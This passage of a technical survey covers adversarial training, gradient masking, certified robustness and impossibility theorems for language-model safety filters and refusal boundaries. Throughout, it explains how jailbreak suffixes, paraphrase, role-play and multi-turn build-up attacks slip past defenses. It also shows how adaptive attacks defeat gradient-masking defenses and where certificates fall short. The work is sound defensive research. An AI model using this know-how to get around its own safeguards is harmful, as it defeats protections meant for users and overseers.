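| Same, with the step lengthened to 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Same, with the step lengthened to 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two failed models label ordinary images as well as the others do, so a standard accuracy test would miss the problem.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by exposing the model to a wider variety of changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by forcing every pixel change in PGD training to be +8/255 or −8/255. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so variety didn't seem to matter. Shortening the single step to 7/255 with no randomness worked about as well as a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that the random start helps by making the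 average change smaller, which makes the first-order estimate more accurate.

To test how far the gradient can be trusted, they also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the allowed range. It is 1 if the loss is linear there. During one-step training, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training data. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that the model had become twice as robust.

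The same failure occurred in a network with one layer of four filters, which was small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified slight noise, pushing many neurons across their ReLU kinks. Removing that filter raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deeper networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't trace the failure to particular filters.

Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes low alignment. It prevented the sudden failure on CIFAR-10 even for larger changes, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) found that, in a simple network, keeping the loss close to linear may be enough to prevent the failure but isn't necessary. A drop in alignment is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't fully explain the failure.

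### Penalizing errors in the first-order estimate

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalized the first-order error directly. Their measure is the largest error anywhere in S:

γ = max_{δ ∈ S} |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

The loss can't change by more than |δ·∇L(x)| + γ, so keeping both terms small limits how much an attack can raise it. If γ is small, the loss can't stay flat and then suddenly rise by a large amount within S. In terms of refusal, the penalty either smooths the boundary or moves it out of the attacker's reach.

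In ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 when the inner search took one or two steps, and around 0.1 when it took four or more. Under a strong attack, models trained with one or two steps had zero accuracy, while those trained with four steps reached 45.91% and those trained with sixteen reached 46.14%. With the penalty, training with two steps gave 44.50%.

The penalty also saved time on ImageNet, a much larger set of photos. With ε = 4/255, two-step training with the penalty took 7 hours and reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, while 30-step training without it took 36 hours and reached 39.7%. But with ε = 16/255, accuracy under attack was about 6% with both methods, and the penalty lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 64.1% to 51.2%.

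Computing γ requires a gradient search for the change to the input at which the first-order estimate is most wrong. Qin and colleagues start the search from a random change because the estimate is exact to first order at the original input, so the slope of the error there is zero. The search could still miss a narrow transition between two plateaus, and the penalty would then miss the kind of boundary that causes the most trouble.

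### Replacing ReLU with smooth functions

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested whether ReLU's kink weakens adversarial training. They trained an ImageNet classifier with a one-step search and tested it with 200 steps of PGD. In some versions, they kept ReLU in the network but computed the backward pass with the slope of softplus, a smooth approximation:

softplus(x) = (1/10) · log(1 + e^(10x))

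This separates the effect of better gradients from the effect of a different network:

| Where they used a smooth function | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Gradients for the inner search | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradients for the outer update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Gradients for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| The whole network, using SiLU | 69.7% | 42.3% |

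Better gradients helped the outer update, which trains the network's weights, more than the inner search for adversarial examples. Giving the ReLU network a two-step search instead of better gradients raised its accuracy under attack by only 0.6 percentage points, and doubling its training time lowered that accuracy by 1.8 points.

Qin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After ordinary adversarial training, one of their CIFAR-10 networks had 46.9% accuracy under the strongest attack when it used ReLU and 49.8% when it used softplus.

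Developers of language models can't expect to repeat this gain, because most newer models already use SiLU, GeLU or something similar. Smooth functions also don't prevent plateaus, as the steep logistic curves show.

### How to detect gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied gradient masking in 2018 under the name "obfuscated gradients". A defense can hide nearby failures from a gradient search by including an operation with no useful gradient, adding randomness, or making gradients vanish or explode. Training can also produce masking by accident, as one-step adversarial training does.

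Attackers can work around a missing slope by using the slope of a similar smooth function, and around randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. JPEG compression, for example, involves rounding, which has no useful slope. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) reports that JPEG compression kept one ImageNet model's accuracy at 41% against a PGD attack that ignored the compression, but an attack using both workarounds reduced accuracy to zero.

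Several checks can reveal masking:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Compare one-step and many-step attacks | The one-step attack succeeds more often |
| Try attacks that don't use the model's gradient | They succeed more often than gradient attacks |
| Sample random changes | They find failures that the gradient search missed |
| Increase the size of the allowed change | Accuracy stays high even when success should be easy |
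| Compare the gradient with slopes measured from small steps | The two disagree |
| Plot the loss around an input | The surface is jagged, stepped or flat |

Mądry and colleagues point to an implausible result in an earlier study, which reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same gray square, which no classifier can label correctly.

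Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. Guesmi and Shafique's own defense, DRIFT, sends each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random. They trained the filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions. To rule out gradient masking, they plotted the loss on a grid along two random perpendicular directions, averaging over 128 random draws at each point, and found a smooth, almost flat surface.

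But two directions reveal little about a space with about 150,000 dimensions, one for each value in a standard 224 × 224 color image. The plot also covers little distance. If the directions have length 1, as the description implies, the plot's corners are about 0.017 from the image. An attack that changes every value by 4/255 moves the image a distance of about 6, more than 300 times as far. A steep transition could easily lie outside the plot but within the attack's range.

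Guesmi and Shafique also compared the gradient with slopes measured along random directions. The two typically disagreed by 0.005 to 0.008. The median gradient length was 1.67, so the slope along a random direction should be only about 1.67/√150,000, or 0.004. Because the disagreement was at least as large as the slope, the check provides little evidence about whether the gradient is accurate.

Strengthening the attack lowered the measured accuracy. With ε = 4/255, one model's accuracy was 57.6% when the attacker averaged each gradient over five random draws (the number used in the main tests), 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty. Accuracy was still falling at twenty draws, so the defense's true robustness could be lower still.

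### Training on perturbed embeddings and activations

Adversarial training of language models usually aims for a refusal rather than a correct label. Searching over text for attacks is slow, so in 2024 Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed token embeddings instead. The same year, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed activations inside the network. MixAT (2025) combines embedding perturbations with reworded prompts, so the model also trains on attacks that a user could type.

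How far the search can move matters a great deal if the boundary is sharp. Take the earlier logistic curve from refusal at a = 0 to a harmful reply at a = 1. These are the probabilities of a harmful reply at the edge of the allowed range:

| Furthest allowed move | k = 10 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 98% |

If training penalizes harmful replies with the loss −log(1 − p), the gradient with respect to the log-odds has magnitude p. For k = 40, p stays close to zero throughout a search limited to 0.3, so the outer update gets almost no training signal even if the search finds the worst point in that range. The gentler curve gives a useful signal well before the midpoint. Experiments have found plateaus around real activations, so a search that stays close to a real activation may train the model only where it already refuses.

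Allowing larger moves can also make the model refuse harmless requests. In image training, the correct label is supposed to stay the same throughout S, but in embedding or activation space, a harmless request may lie near a harmful one, so the correct response may change within S. Suppose the harmless request is at 0, the harmful one is at 1 and the right boundary is at 0.5. Training the model to refuse everything within 0.7 of the harmful request pushes the boundary to 0.3 or lower, so the model also refuses harmless requests between the new boundary and 0.5.

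Attack success can fall after adversarial training because the boundary moved away from the harmful request, became smoother, or took on a shape that keeps gradient attacks from finding the remaining failures. To tell which of these happened, developers also need to run attacks that don't use gradients, measure refusal rates on nearby harmless requests, and measure refusal probability at points between the harmful and harmless requests.

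### Training on matched harmful and harmless requests

In September 2026, López-Ávila and colleagues measured refusal on both sides of the boundary. They used a generator to write pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in intent, such as one for political manipulation and one for neutral political information. The method has no inner search, so plateaus can't distort its results.

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation, using only harmful requests. The model's refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its average rate of unsafe replies on three broader tests fell from 26.3% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of 250 safe prompts that look risky, up from 2%. Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from moving the refusal boundary so far that it included many harmless requests.

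Adding about 5,000 harmless requests from the pairs corrected much of this near the political boundary. For these examples, training kept the model's output close to what it had been before. The table shows refusal rates on 1,539 new pairs, in a separate comparison that started from a less extreme model:

| Training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without harmless requests from the pairs | 91.9% | 32.9% |
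| With them | 87.7% | 4.2% |

The boundary moved toward the harmful side, and the gap in log-odds between the refusal rates for harmful and acceptable requests grew from 3.1 to 5.1. The shift alone doesn't explain the result, because if the gap had stayed at 3.1, reducing needless refusals to 4.2% would have cut refusals of harmful requests to about 50%.

If refusal probability followed a single logistic curve from the harmless request in a pair to the harmful one, training would have moved the curve's midpoint from 23% to 61% of the way along and made the curve about 1.6 times as steep. But these figures are averages over many pairs, and an average curve can steepen because the model tells the requests apart better, even if refusal probability changes no faster along any one path. Measuring refusal probability while gradually moving embeddings or activations from one request to its partner,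 before and after training, would show whether the boundary itself became sharper.

For the harmless examples, López-Ávila and colleagues also tried replacing answers from another dataset with checked answers from Qwen3-8B itself. Needless refusals on the risky-looking prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe replies increased modestly. All these results come from one model and one topic. The researchers also hadn't fully checked the training and test prompts for near-duplicates, which could make the improvement on new pairs look larger than it is.

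## Proofs that a model's behavior is safe within a given distance

Adversarial training can fix only the failures that its search finds, whereas a certificate covers every input within a stated distance, including those that no search would reach. Researchers build certificates mainly by limiting the function's slope, tracking the range of values each layer can produce, or averaging the output over random noise.

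One example shows how the three compare. An input at x = 0 on a line has a harm score close to 0, and the score crosses a threshold of 0.5 at x = 0.5. A perfect certificate would cover a distance of 0.5.

### Dividing by the steepest slope

A Lipschitz certificate divides the gap between the score and the threshold by the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the score is the logistic curve

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−200(x − 0.5)))

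The score's slope peaks at 200/4 = 50, so the certified safe distance is 0.5/50 = 0.01, one-fiftieth of the true distance. If the score jumps at the boundary, this method can't certify any safe distance.

The certified distance is small because its calculation allows for the steepest slope at every point. Between −0.47 and 0.47, the slope never exceeds about 0.49, so the score can rise by at most 0.23 over a distance of 0.47. That is too little to reach the threshold, which certifies a distance of 0.47. Using log-odds certifies an even larger distance on this curve. The log-odds start at −100 and rise by exactly 200 per unit, so they reach the threshold of zero after 100/200 = 0.5.

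Both remedies require facts about the function that are hard to establish for a large network. Castin and colleagues note that estimating the Lipschitz constant of even a plain feed-forward network is NP-hard, so probably no efficient general method exists. Multiplying the layers' constants together is easier, but the result is usually far too large and can grow with the length of the prompt.

### Splitting at each kink

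Bound propagation starts with the range of allowed inputs and works forward through the network, computing a range at each layer that must contain every possible activation. If the highest harm score in the final range is below the threshold, the proof is complete.

The two-neuron curve from the mathematical analysis, ReLU(10(x − 0.45)) − ReLU(10(x − 0.55)), can be certified safe for inputs from −0.49 to 0.49 by checking two cases. The second neuron is off throughout this range, so only the first affects the score. Up to 0.45 the score is 0, and above that it is 10(x − 0.45), which is at most 0.4. Both are below the threshold of 0.5, and the same argument works for any distance short of 0.5. The kink at 0.45 adds a case to check but doesn't weaken the proof.

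Plain ranges can be much too wide, though. Suppose we want to prove that every input from 0.6 to 1.4 is harmful. The first neuron's output lies between 1.5 and 9.5 and the second's between 0.5 and 8.5, so subtracting one range from the other puts the score between −7 and 9. The true score is 1 throughout, because both neurons depend on the same x and their changes cancel. Better methods track this dependence by bounding each neuron with linear formulas.

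If these bounds are inconclusive, branch-and-bound software picks a neuron that could be on or off, bounds each case separately and repeats. With m undecided neurons there may be 2ᵐ cases, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The same approach could handle a jump caused by expert routing, with one case for each choice of experts.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact certification method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Chinchilla has billions of activations.

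### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each and returns the most common label. It doesn't require analyzing the network. The probability of each label under the noise changes smoothly as the input changes, even if the original classifier's output changes abruptly.

To find how far the input can safely move, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in every direction, and let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the verdict "acceptable". An attacker then moves the input by δ. This makes each noisy point z more or less likely, by a factor of

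exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²)

The factor depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. We know nothing about the classifier except p_A, so we must assume the worst one possible. That classifier accepts exactly the points that the move makes rarest, those furthest in the direction opposite to δ. Its boundary is therefore flat, perpendicular to δ and a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

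The move brings the input closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖, so the probability of "acceptable" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

No larger radius is possible from p_A alone, because the classifier might be the worst one.

If the example had a true jump at 0.5 instead of the logistic curve, and σ were 0.1, a noisy copy would stay on the acceptable side with probability Φ(5), or about 0.9999997, so R = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. This equals the actual distance to the boundary, because a single flat boundary is the worst case the certificate has to cover.

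The result is also a kind of Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues mention a later proof that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Whoever runs the method sets this bound by choosing the noise level σ, however steep the original network is.

In practice, nobody knows p_A exactly. If all n noisy copies get the same verdict, we can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n), which gives these certificates for σ = 0.1:

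| Noisy copies, all acceptable | Certified distance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.38 |

Certifying the full 0.5 would take about 24 million copies that all agree, but about seven of those would probably land beyond the boundary. More noise works better here. With σ at 0.2, a typical sample of 10,000 copies certifies about 0.47, even though some of them cross the boundary. More noise helps only because this line has a single boundary, with nothing harmful on the other side of the input.

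The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a developer has to deploy that version, which runs the original many times per input. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photos as correctly labeled within a distance of 0.5, using 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds per photo. Changing every value in a photo by 4/255, as in the attack on DRIFT, moves it about twelve times that distance.

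### Early certificates for text

A certified ball in embedding space may contain no text except the original prompt. Most text certificates therefore count edits to characters or tokens.

Erase-and-check, a method from 2023, needs no noise. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on all 21 versions, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags a harmful request on its own, an attacker can't hide that request by adding up to 20 tokens to the end, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. The proof doesn't depend on slopes. Guarding against tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt takes far more computation. Allowing for three insertions in a 100-token prompt requires 166,750 extra checks.

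SmoothLLM, also from 2023, is closer to randomized smoothing. It copies the prompt, randomly perturbs each copy and combines the outputs (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025). Its original certificate assumed that an adversarial suffix always fails once at least k of its characters change, which amounts to assuming a sharp boundary around every attack.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B and found a gradual decline instead. For random character changes in Llama 2, their fitted curve for the attack success rate was

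0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This is 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k changes, and estimate ε from experiments.

The new assumption is more realistic, but it doesn't give a worst-case proof. Suppose ε is 5% because one attack in twenty survives every perturbation. Voting over more copies would never stop those attacks, but the formula applies as if every attack failed 95% of the time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that attackers don't adapt to the defense.

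### A bound that holds for any detector

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies a detector that decides whether a request is harmful, and avoids assumptions about attacks. In one version, the noise masks each token with probability β, and the system flags the request if the detector flags more than a certain share of the masked copies.

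Suppose an attacker changes d tokens of a harmful request. With probability βᵈ, the noise masks all of them, and the detector can't tell the changed request from the original. If it flags a share p_A of the original's copies, at most 1 − βᵈ of that can come from the cases where a changed token remains visible. It must therefore flag at least

p_A − (1 − βᵈ)

of the changed request's copies.

This guarantee is weak. With 10% of tokens masked and two tokens changed, βᵈ is 0.01, so a detector that flags 99.9% of the original's copies is guaranteed to flag only 0.9% of the new ones. Chen and colleagues get useful certificates by setting the cutoff at 0.0046%, which means about one flagged copy in 22,000 is enough to block a request. Even then, a perfect detector can't certify more than four changes at 10% masking. When they raised the cutoff to 10%, the average certificate fell to zero in the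 configurations they checked.

They tested 50 short harmful requests, using a million noisy copies of each. The table shows the average number of token changes certified, for masking and for replacement with random tokens:

| Model used as the detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

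At a hundred runs per second, a million copies would take almost three hours per request.

A certificate much larger than two tokens would make no sense for these requests, because Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an attacker could change an average of only 2.12 tokens before a request might stop being harmful. For longer text, the certificate falls further below the estimate. When they repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.60, but the masking certificate rose only to 6.84 with 25% of tokens masked. The formula allows at most seven tokens in that setting, so a better detector would hardly raise the certificate.

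Certificates are also larger if the attacker can change only part of the prompt. With the first ten tokens fixed and 20 padding tokens added at the end, Llama-3-8B's average certificate was 6.57 substitutions for masking and 6.41 for random replacement. These certificates cover only substitutions within the padded region, not suffixes of arbitrary length. *AdaptDel* (2025) instead uses random deletions as the noise, at an adaptable rate.

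### Images, conversations and a faulty proof

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a filter that reads text and images together. The paper uses memes whose text and image each look safe alone but are unsafe together. Certifying the text and image separately doesn't certify them jointly, because an attacker could stay within both limits and still change the filter's verdict on the combination.

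The joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 added suffix tokens. That average includes only the roughly 100 of 400 memes that at least one method could certify. Adding more noise raises the number of tokens covered but lowers the share of examples certified. Replacing 10% of suffix tokens with random ones certified 82% of examples, for an average of 2.29 tokens, while replacing all of them certified 41%, for an average of 8. The default method took about 500 seconds per input on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

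If edits could fall anywhere in the text, the average certified distance was only 0.33 tokens. Delattre and colleagues attribute this to the sharpness of the boundary, saying that changing one or two tokens often switches the decision. That may be true, but a small certified distance doesn't establish it, because it can mean either that the boundary is close or that the bound is loose, as the value of 0.01 on the logistic curve shows.

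In August 2026, Liu, Chong and colleagues, in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, turned to whole conversations. If a model stays safe with probability at least 0.95 on each turn, the simplest bound for ten turns is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. They tried to improve on this by sorting conversations into groups and bounding the risk within and between groups. For attackers who change up to five characters per message, they report these lower bounds on the probability that every turn stays safe:

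| Model | 5 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Even taken at face value, 0.55 allows failures in 45% of conversations. The figures are better described as estimates than proofs, because the theorems require the worst case over every possible state of a conversation, and Liu and colleagues estimate it from 100 samples per group. They derive one of the quantities from Lipschitz constants, but note that the resulting bound is often zero in practice.

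The reported numbers don't fully match the theorems either. The main bound is defined as a simpler bound multiplied by a factor of at most 1, so it should never exceed the simpler one. But for Llama 2 over five turns, the reported values are 0.36 for the main bound and 0.34 for the simpler one.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger claim but has a more serious problem. Its method hides a random selection of tokens and takes a majority vote over the resulting verdicts. The paper reports an average certificate of 14.6 token edits against one attack when the model keeps 70% of the tokens. However, the theorem understates how far ahead the winning verdict must be. The proof requires a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability that the kept tokens include none of the edited ones, but the theorem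 gives the threshold as 1 − 2ρ.

For a single edit, ρ is 0.3, so the proof requires a lead of more than 1.4. That is impossible because the shares of the vote add up to 1, so the method certifies no edits at that setting. Even the theorem's mistaken condition would allow at most seven edits with the paper's 100,000 samples.

### What an edit budget leaves out

An ordinary paraphrase can change every word of a request, far more than a limit of two tokens allows. Role-play and a gradual build-up over several messages also fall outside that limit. Liu and colleagues tested one build-up attack and found that models stayed safe at rates above their bounds, but the bounds don't cover attacks of that kind.

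Counting edits also puts some very different requests close together, such as the earlier questions about killing a process and killing a person. If a filter flags the question about a person, a valid certificate for one substitution guarantees that the filter also flags the question about a process, which is a false alarm.

Chen and colleagues raise a similar problem with suffixes. As the noise on the rest of the prompt approaches 100%, the detector receives only the fixed beginning, and the certified suffix length can become infinite. But a suffix telling the model to refuse and explain the danger could make a harmful request reasonable, and the detector would still have to flag it.

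The judge's mistakes also carry over to every certificate. If a detector misses a harmful request, the certificate has no correct verdict to protect. Certifying the detector's verdict on a request also guarantees nothing about the model's reply if the request gets through. Liu and colleagues do judge replies, but by default they use refusal patterns and a list of unsafe keywords, so a harmful reply that avoids those keywords could count as safe.

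### Harmless prompts near the boundary

Smoothing can make a classifier reject harmless prompts even without an attack. Suppose a harmless prompt is 0.02 from a sharp boundary and σ is 0.1. The original classifier always accepts it, but about 42% of noisy copies land on the harmful side, so a majority vote of ten copies would reject it about a fifth of the time. More copies would make the vote reliable. Cohen and colleagues also let the classifier abstain when the vote is close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet photos with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

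Sampling more noisy copies doesn't help if the acceptable region is narrow. For example, a harmless prompt might lie in the middle of a strip 0.2 wide, with harmful regions on both sides. With σ at 0.1, 68% of noisy copies stay inside the strip and the prompt passes. With σ at 0.2, only 38% do, so the smoothed classifier rejects a prompt that the original accepts. The extra noise that improved the certificate on the line with one boundary causes a false alarm here.

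A very low cutoff also moves the boundary. Smoothing leaves a flat boundary in place when the cutoff is one half. Chen and colleagues' cutoff of 0.0046%, with σ at 0.1, moves the same boundary 0.39 toward the harmless side, because enough noisy copies of a prompt that close still cross the original boundary to trigger the filter. A text filter could therefore block a harmless request about killing a process because a few in 100,000 randomly edited copies look violent.

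Chen and colleagues chose the cutoff by testing benign prompts from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat questions, and caution that the results are not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. Most ordinary questions are also far from the boundary, so a better test would use harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as those in the matched pairs that Schwarz and López-Ávila and colleagues wrote.

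## Theorems on what continuous input filters cannot do

A filter can rewrite a risky prompt instead of blocking it, for example by turning a request for a poison recipe into a question about storing chemicals safely. In April 2026, Bhatt and colleagues proved that no such filter can have three desirable properties at once, a result they call the defense trilemma. A computer has checked the proof in the Lean language, so the open question is how well its assumptions fit real filters.

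### The theorem and its proof

As before, f is a continuous harm score on a space of prompts and τ is the threshold. The filter D turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x), which then goes to the model. The three properties are:

- Continuity: prompts that are close together get rewrites that are close together.
- Utility preservation: D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ, so safe prompts pass through unchanged.
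- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every x, so the model never receives an unsafe prompt.

The theorem assumes that the space is connected (all in one piece), contains both safe and unsafe prompts, and meets a technical condition that ordinary spaces satisfy.

The proof starts with the set of prompts that D leaves unchanged. If a sequence of these prompts approaches a limit, D leaves the limit unchanged too, because D is continuous. The set therefore contains all its limits, so it is closed.

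The safe region is open, because a small enough change to a safe prompt keeps its score below τ. It is neither empty nor the whole space, so in a connected space it can't also be closed. Some sequence of safe prompts therefore approaches a prompt z outside the region. The score f(z) is a limit of scores below τ, so it can't exceed τ, and it can't be below τ because z isn't safe. So f(z) = τ. D leaves every prompt in the sequence unchanged, so it leaves z unchanged too, and completeness fails at z.

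### How serious the failure is

Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, the harm score of x is x, and the threshold is ½. A filter leaves x unchanged up to ½ and replaces larger values with 1 − x, so 0.9 becomes 0.1. The filter is continuous because both rules give ½ at the boundary. It fails only at ½, where the score equals the threshold.

A small safety margin removes even that failure. The filter D(x) = min(x, 0.49) is continuous and never outputs a score above 0.49. It alters only safe prompts that score between 0.49 and 0.5, apart from the unsafe ones, and changes those safe scores by less than 0.01. Bhatt and colleagues say the impossibility still holds if the filter may change safe scores by up to ε, but their theorem for that case shows only that some filtered score is at least τ − ε, which here is 0.49 and therefore safe.

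A margin doesn't help if unsafe prompts lie between safe ones. Suppose the prompts near 0 and 1 are safe and harm peaks at ½. A continuous filter that leaves 0 and 1 unchanged must, by the intermediate value theorem, output every number in between, including the most harmful prompt. With more dimensions, a filter can route prompts around an unsafe region unless safe prompts surround it.

Control theory has a similar result. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows that, for safe regions of certain shapes, a continuous controller that keeps a system inside the region must bring it to rest somewhere. No such controller therefore exists for a system that can't stop.

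### Prompts near the boundary

Bhatt and colleagues also limit how far a filter can lower scores near z. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the harm score and K that of the filter. Because D leaves z in place, it sends a prompt at distance d from z to a point within Kd of z. The score there is within LKd of the threshold, so

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LKd

In the first example L and K are both 1, so the filter must leave a prompt at 0.6 with a score of at least 0.4, and it gives the prompt exactly 0.4. That score is below the threshold and therefore safe. The bound limits only how far below the threshold the filter can push a prompt, and it gets weaker as the boundary gets sharper. If L were 50, a prompt 0.01 from z could get a score as low as 0.

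A related theorem gives a minimum volume for the band of prompts with scores between τ − ε and τ. In n dimensions, the minimum is Vₙ(ε/4L)ⁿ, where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. With ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the minimum is about 0.002 in two dimensions and 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in ten. In 768 dimensions, the size of one token's embedding in GPT-2 small, it is about 10⁻¹⁸⁶⁷. The actual band can be far larger. If the score is the first coordinate in a unit cube, the band can fill a tenth of the cube in any number of dimensions.

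### When some prompts stay unsafe

A stronger theorem gives a condition under which some filtered prompts stay above the threshold. It uses ℓ, the largest change in score per unit of distance along the moves the filter makes. A prompt at distance d from z ends up within Kd of z, so the filter moves it by at most (K + 1)d and lowers its score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. If the score rises from z with a slope G greater than ℓ(K + 1), the filter can't offset the rise, and a region of positive volume stays unsafe.

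For example, suppose a prompt has coordinates x and y, its score is 5x + y, and the threshold is 0. Two filters can change only y, and they change it in proportion to the amount e by which the score exceeds the threshold:

| | Lower y by 0.1e | Lower y by 2e |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's Lipschitz constant K | 1.24 | 10.1 |
| ℓ(K + 1) | 2.24 | 11.1 |
| Steepest slope of the score, G | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Filtered score of a prompt that scored 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

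The first filter meets the condition for failure and leaves every unsafe prompt unsafe. The second makes them all safe and fails only on prompts exactly on the boundary. The second filter is still continuous, but its output changes about ten times as fast as its input, so it is closer to a sharp decision.

The condition can't hold if ℓ equals L, because G can't exceed L. The theorem therefore usually doesn't apply to a filter that moves prompts in the direction in which harm falls fastest. But a filter that has to preserve the user's meaning may not be able to move prompts that way, so the condition could still matter in practice.

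Bhatt and colleagues extend the basic theorem to conversations by applying it at each turn. They also extend it to filters that rewrite prompts at random, provided the average score after filtering is continuous and matches the original score on safe prompts. The average is then exactly τ at some boundary prompt, so either every rewrite of that prompt scores τ or some rewrites are unsafe.

They also predict that the band of failures widens when the filtered prompt passes through a chain of tools, but their formula guarantees a narrower one. Without tools, and with L and K equal to 1, prompts within 0.05 of z must keep scores of at least τ − 0.05. Ten tools, each with a Lipschitz constant of 2, multiply the constant by 1,024, so the same guarantee covers only prompts within about 0.00005 of z.

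### Ways around the theorem

Dropping the continuity requirement is enough to avoid these limits. In the first example, a filter that leaves x unchanged below ½ and sends everything else to 0 is complete and never alters a safe prompt. A sharp decision in the safeguard is therefore useful here, even though a sharp boundary in a model makes the model harder to search with gradients.

The theorem also doesn't apply to filters that reject prompts, because a refusal is not a point in the space of prompts. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, a companion page to the paper, lists other defenses that the theorem doesn't cover, including output checks, safety training, changes to the model's design and human review. These exceptions include much of what developers use. The paper's introduction gives classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the filters it addresses, but the theorem doesn't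 apply to a classifier that blocks the prompts it flags.

A filter that rejects prompts still has to estimate harm, and a cutoff low enough to catch every harmful prompt can also block harmless ones, as with Schwarz's probes. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that an input filter reached an average precision of 0.997 on 970 prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. Stricter thresholds still refused more legitimate requests, and looser ones let more harmful requests through. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an undefended model refused 8% of 100 benign prompts, and adding either a separate guard model or a probe on a middle layer raised this to 26%.

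### From text to a continuous space

Because tokens are discrete, the space of actual prompts isn't connected. Bhatt and colleagues themselves show that the theorem fails without connectedness. If there are only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, a filter that sends both to the safe one has all three properties. (Every function on a set of isolated points counts as continuous.)

They answer that researchers can always fit a continuous score through a finite set of measured ones. *From Discrete to Continuous*, another companion page, gives four prompts with scores of 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95 and a threshold of 0.50. Because the set contains both safe and unsafe prompts, any continuous score that fits their scores must cross the threshold, and the theorem applies to the enlarged space.

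But the failure can then lie at a point that corresponds to no prompt. Suppose the four prompts lie on a line at positions equal to their scores. A filter could leave everything up to 0.50 unchanged. Its output could then fall in a straight line from 0.50 to 0.12 as the input rises from 0.50 to 0.76, and stay at 0.12 after that. This filter is continuous, leaves both safe prompts unchanged, and replaces both unsafe prompts with the safest one. It fails only at 0.50, where there is no prompt.

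*Formal Framework* argues that production systems are effectively continuous because their classifiers output continuous scores and their rewriting uses embeddings. That argument applies to a filter that passes altered embeddings or activations straight to the model, but not to one that outputs text, because choosing a token is a discontinuous step. Comparing a classifier's score with a cutoff is also discontinuous.

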